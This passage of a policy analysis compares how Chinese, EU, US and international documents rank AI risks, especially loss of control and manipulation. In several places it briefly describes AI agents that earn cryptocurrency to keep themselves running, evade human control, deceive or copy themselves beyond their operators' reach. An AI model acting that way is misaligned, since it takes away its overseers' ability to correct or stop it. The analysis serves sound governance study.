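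The American government moved in the opposite direction to the Chinese one. It nominated Saif Khan of the Commerce Department to the panel in 2025 but nominated nobody for 2026, when 29 countries did. Many researchers at American institutions still contributed to the report.

China nominated a member of the panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback and the independent writers decided what to include, so the report is not a statement of Chinese policy. Still, Chinese experts had a chance to object to the section on loss of control, and it remained in both editions.

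Several people and organisations also take part in both Chinese and international discussions of AI risk. Zeng advised on the international report and wrote about the same dangers in China. Concordia contributes to international reports and translates Chinese ones for foreign readers. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who has analysed TC260's framework, was in the international report's 2026 writing group. When a Chinese report and the international one describe loss of control in similar terms, their writers may therefore not have reached that view independently.

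#### Fudan's introduction to the report

Later that February, Fudan University published a short introduction to the 2026 edition, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. Liu and Yuan (2026) describe its subject as governance "in the balance between risks and opportunities" and ask whether the world has become safer or faces a more complex situation.

Liu and Yuan's English introduction refers to opportunities, which brings the report closer to China's official formula of balancing development and security. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that AI has significant benefits, but they concentrate on risks and how to manage them. The introduction is an example of how a Chinese institution can present a foreign report on risk as one about balancing risk and opportunity. It names no individual risk, so it does not show how Liu and Yuan would rank loss of control.

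### The EU Code and the Singapore Consensus

The European Union has a firmer requirement on loss of control. Under its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks from their most capable models:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

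Signing the Code is voluntary, but it offers companies a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Depending on the model, a company may also have to assess risks beyond the four. The Code does not rank the four, but it gives them priority over risks that a company considers only when they are relevant.

The four risks that are always on the EU Code's list include loss of control but not political content. This is the clearest contrast with China's binding rules, which require tests for political content but not for loss of control. The four also exclude leaks of ordinary personal data, but this does not mean that European regulators neglect them, since the EU has separate data protection law.

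*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) covers research, not regulation. Singapore brought together more than 100 participants from 13 countries in May, and the organisers published the result in July. It lists assessing loss-of-control risk as one of five research areas under risk assessment. It also includes loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development among seven policy areas, along with subjects such as cyber misuse, child safety and mental health.

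Casper and Mindermann define loss of control more broadly than the main scenarios in the International AI Safety Report. Their definition includes people deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents or gradually handing economic and political influence to AI. They mention agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and report fears that some could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". They also caution that assessing loss of control is still more prediction than empirical science.

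Research priorities can differ from risk priorities. Researchers may need to work hardest on a danger because nobody can yet measure it, even if they think another causes more harm today. The Singapore Consensus also excludes policy research, so ranking loss of control against the AI divide or a country's access to chips is outside its scope.

Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese institutions: Brian Tse of Concordia, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Two people from CAICT contributed, as did staff from Alibaba, Ant Group and Huawei. All took part as individuals, so their involvement did not change CAICT's "medium-low" rating. Still, it suggests that treating loss of control as a research priority is acceptable at the institutions that test Chinese models.

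Agreement is even stronger on practical safeguards for agents. A companion report to the Singapore Consensus recommends ten principles, including traceable identity, the fewest permissions necessary and human oversight. TC260 recommended very similar steps two months later. People with different priorities can accept these safeguards because they are useful whether or not an agent is misaligned.

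### Nine risks in three sets of documents

The next table compares the 2026 international report with TC260's framework and CAICT's publications. The TC260 column uses version 3.0 except where it names another, and the priorities in the CAICT column date from November 2025.

| Risk | International AI Safety Report 2026 | TC260 framework | CAICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Own section, under malfunctions | Fourth inherent risk, with further entries under cybersecurity and derivative risks | "Medium-low" priority; part of the test benchmark since February 2026 |
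| Political content | No section | Application risk, after agents, robots and cyberattacks | No priority given; content security is a main subject of its tests |
| Manipulation | Own section, under malicious use | Application risks such as cognitive warfare and information cocoons | No priority given; the origin of content is a near-term focus |
| Data | No section; privacy had one in 2025 | Seven inherent risks | "Medium" priority for leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
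| Cyberattacks | Own section, under malicious use | Separate group of application risks | No priority given; 15 coding models tested for misuse |
| Weapons | Own section on biological and chemical risks | In version 2.0, described as loss of control over knowledge | Not discussed in the November 2025 report |
| Jobs | Own section, under systemic risks | In version 2.0, a derivative risk | No priority given |
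| AI divide | No section; the research divide had one in 2025 | In version 1.0, an entry shared with discrimination | No priority given |
| Supply chains | No section | Last inherent risk | No priority given |

The documents differ most in what they cover. The International AI Safety Report has sections on five of the nine risks, while TC260 has covered all nine across its versions. The International AI Safety Report, TC260 and CAICT all cover loss of control, but only CAICT compares it directly with another risk. CAICT published no priority for seven of the nine risks.

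The four risks without a section in the international report were left out for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues dropped privacy and the research divide when they narrowed the report's scope. They study political uses of AI-generated content but do not treat opposition to a government as a harm in itself. Supply chains matter most to a country that fears losing access to foreign chips, and an international panel is poorly placed to classify one member's export controls as a safety risk to another.

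### Who or what the documents protect

Of the risks that the Chinese and international reports describe in similar terms, manipulation is the one on which they differ most. The International AI Safety Report defines it as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, in contrast to rational persuasion, which relies on honest arguments. The main victim is the person whose choices someone else has steered, although the report also raises concerns about public trust in information.

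The experiments cited in the international syntheses measure individual beliefs. In one, people's answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system and by 9 points after they talked to another person. TC260's "cognitive warfare", by contrast, is about harm to a country. It belongs with ideological security, which means protecting the political order.

Both approaches would cover a fake video that a terrorist group uses to recruit members. They would differ on a chatbot that gives a Chinese user an honest and accurate argument for wider human rights. This would be rational persuasion under the international report, but it could be a threat to state power under the sample questions for China's content standard.

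A chatbot could also add praise for government policy to an answer about something else, as Chinese models did in China Media Project tests. Such an answer would probably pass a test for forbidden content. If the developer had added the praise to change users' opinions without their knowledge, it would come close to what Bengio and colleagues describe as manipulation. They admit that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, so the boundary between influence and manipulation is not always clear in their approach either.

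The scope of data protection also differs. Privacy in the 2025 International AI Safety Report mainly concerned personal information. Chinese data security is broader, so a leaked power-station plan could be a serious data risk even if it contained no personal information.

Weapons information can also fall under different headings. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAICT's 2024 benchmark put hazardous chemicals under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. CAICT later changed the heading to "bottom lines/red lines". A content test checks whether a model gives a forbidden answer, whereas American policy at the time was more concerned with how much more AI would help someone build a weapon than an internet search would.

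The two methods can give different results. Suppose two models refuse every question on a list about dangerous chemicals, but the second will still plan the whole process if the user divides it into harmless-looking steps. Both would get the same score on the content test, but a study comparing what people could achieve with each model would show that the second was more dangerous.

Western documents also use "systemic risk" for different dangers, as Chinese ones do with 失控. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for the effects of widespread AI use, such as job losses, while EU law uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Loss of control is therefore classed as a systemic risk in the EU Code but as a malfunction in the international report.

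### Direct comparisons of American and Chinese documents

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of official and company documents. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American texts, mainly from 2023 onwards. They read each text in its original language and extracted 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American.

Researchers went through each document line by line and labelled passages by risk and proposed remedy. A passage could have several labels, so a rule requiring tests for malware might count under both cybersecurity and model evaluation. The labels came from a Georgetown University archive of AI rules, and the team added a category for dangerous capabilities.

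Two authors then graded each subject independently and discussed disagreements. Strong overlap meant most or all of the material agreed, moderate overlap meant partial agreement with important differences, and weak overlap meant most of the evidence pointed to different views.

| Overlap | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
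| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; models that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data or computing power; liability; trials and testbeds |

The comparison grades loss of control as part of dangerous capabilities, a group that also includes weapons, cyberattacks and persuasion. The team found quite strong overlap between Chinese and American documents on weapons, but only some Chinese concern about self-replication or AI evading human control, which American documents discussed much more. The group's "moderate" grade therefore overstates agreement on loss of control in early 2024.

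That finding is also out of date, because the team collected its documents five months before TC260 published the first version of its framework. The main American source was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded.

#### How the sample affects the result

About 85% of the American passages come from the executive branch, while nearly half of the Chinese ones come from companies. Governments and companies have different reasons to write about risk, so some of the apparent difference between the countries may come from comparing officials with businesses. Siddiqui and colleagues included more Chinese company documents partly because China's AI industry is spread over more firms.

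They also left out think-tank reports, local rules and international declarations, because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public. That makes sense for preparing talks between governments, but it excludes many of the Chinese reports that rank risks, such as CAICT's report setting out its priorities.

The study's eight risk categories also limit the result. None of them covers political content, jobs, supply chains or the AI divide, so the study could not show agreement or disagreement on these as separate risks. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Siddiqui and colleagues observe that Chinese model evaluations concentrate more on politically sensitive content and less on capabilities relevant to national security.

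Privacy is the only risk with weak overlap. The grade measures how similarly the two countries discuss a risk, not how much either cares about it, so it does not show that data is a distinctively Chinese priority. The sample also omits China's Personal Information Protection Law, which regulates privacy in far more detail than most AI documents do.

Even a perfect count of documents could not show how seriously a government takes a risk. An official may mention data leaks in 20 documents because the law already covers them, and say little about loss of control because discussions of it are still private. One long executive order can also contain more passages than several short regulations. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss unpublished discussions and details of how governments apply their rules.

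#### Leaders' statements before the 2025 reports

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by American and Chinese officials, scientists and policy advisers. They found that experts in both countries had expressed concern about AI that escapes human control or improves itself in a rapid "intelligence explosion".

The Chinese examples included Zeng Yi, Ya-Qin Zhang and a paper by computer scientists at Peking University. Wasil and Durgin also quoted a TC260 requirement from early 2024 that developers be cautious with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. TC260 later removed the passage on long-term risks from the content standard, so the quotation is good evidence of an early concern but not of the final rule.

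The study can show that such concern existed, but not how common it was. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" and deliberately chose statements that acknowledged extreme dangers, so a scientist who thought the dangers were exaggerated would have been much less likely to appear. They describe their method as subjective and not meant to be comprehensive.

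One clear difference in emphasis is that Chinese standards also warned about AI output that violated "core Socialist values" or encouraged people to overthrow the state. Chinese discussion has included both this concern and concern about self-replicating models since at least early 2024, before TC260 published its framework. Officials have not had to give up one concern to pay more attention to the other.

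The people who make these comparisons also belong to a small community. Stephen Clare co-wrote the 2025 document study and was a lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Conor McGlynn worked on both. Saad Siddiqui contributed to the Singapore Consensus. They know the subject well, but another team might have started with different categories, such as ideological security or technological dependence.

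A survey could separate researchers' opinions from the purposes of official documents. It would have to give Chinese and Western researchers the same list of risks and ask them the same question, such as which risk deserves more money over the next five years. It should also describe events, such as "an agent copies itself to computers that its operators cannot reach", instead of using the contested term "loss of control".
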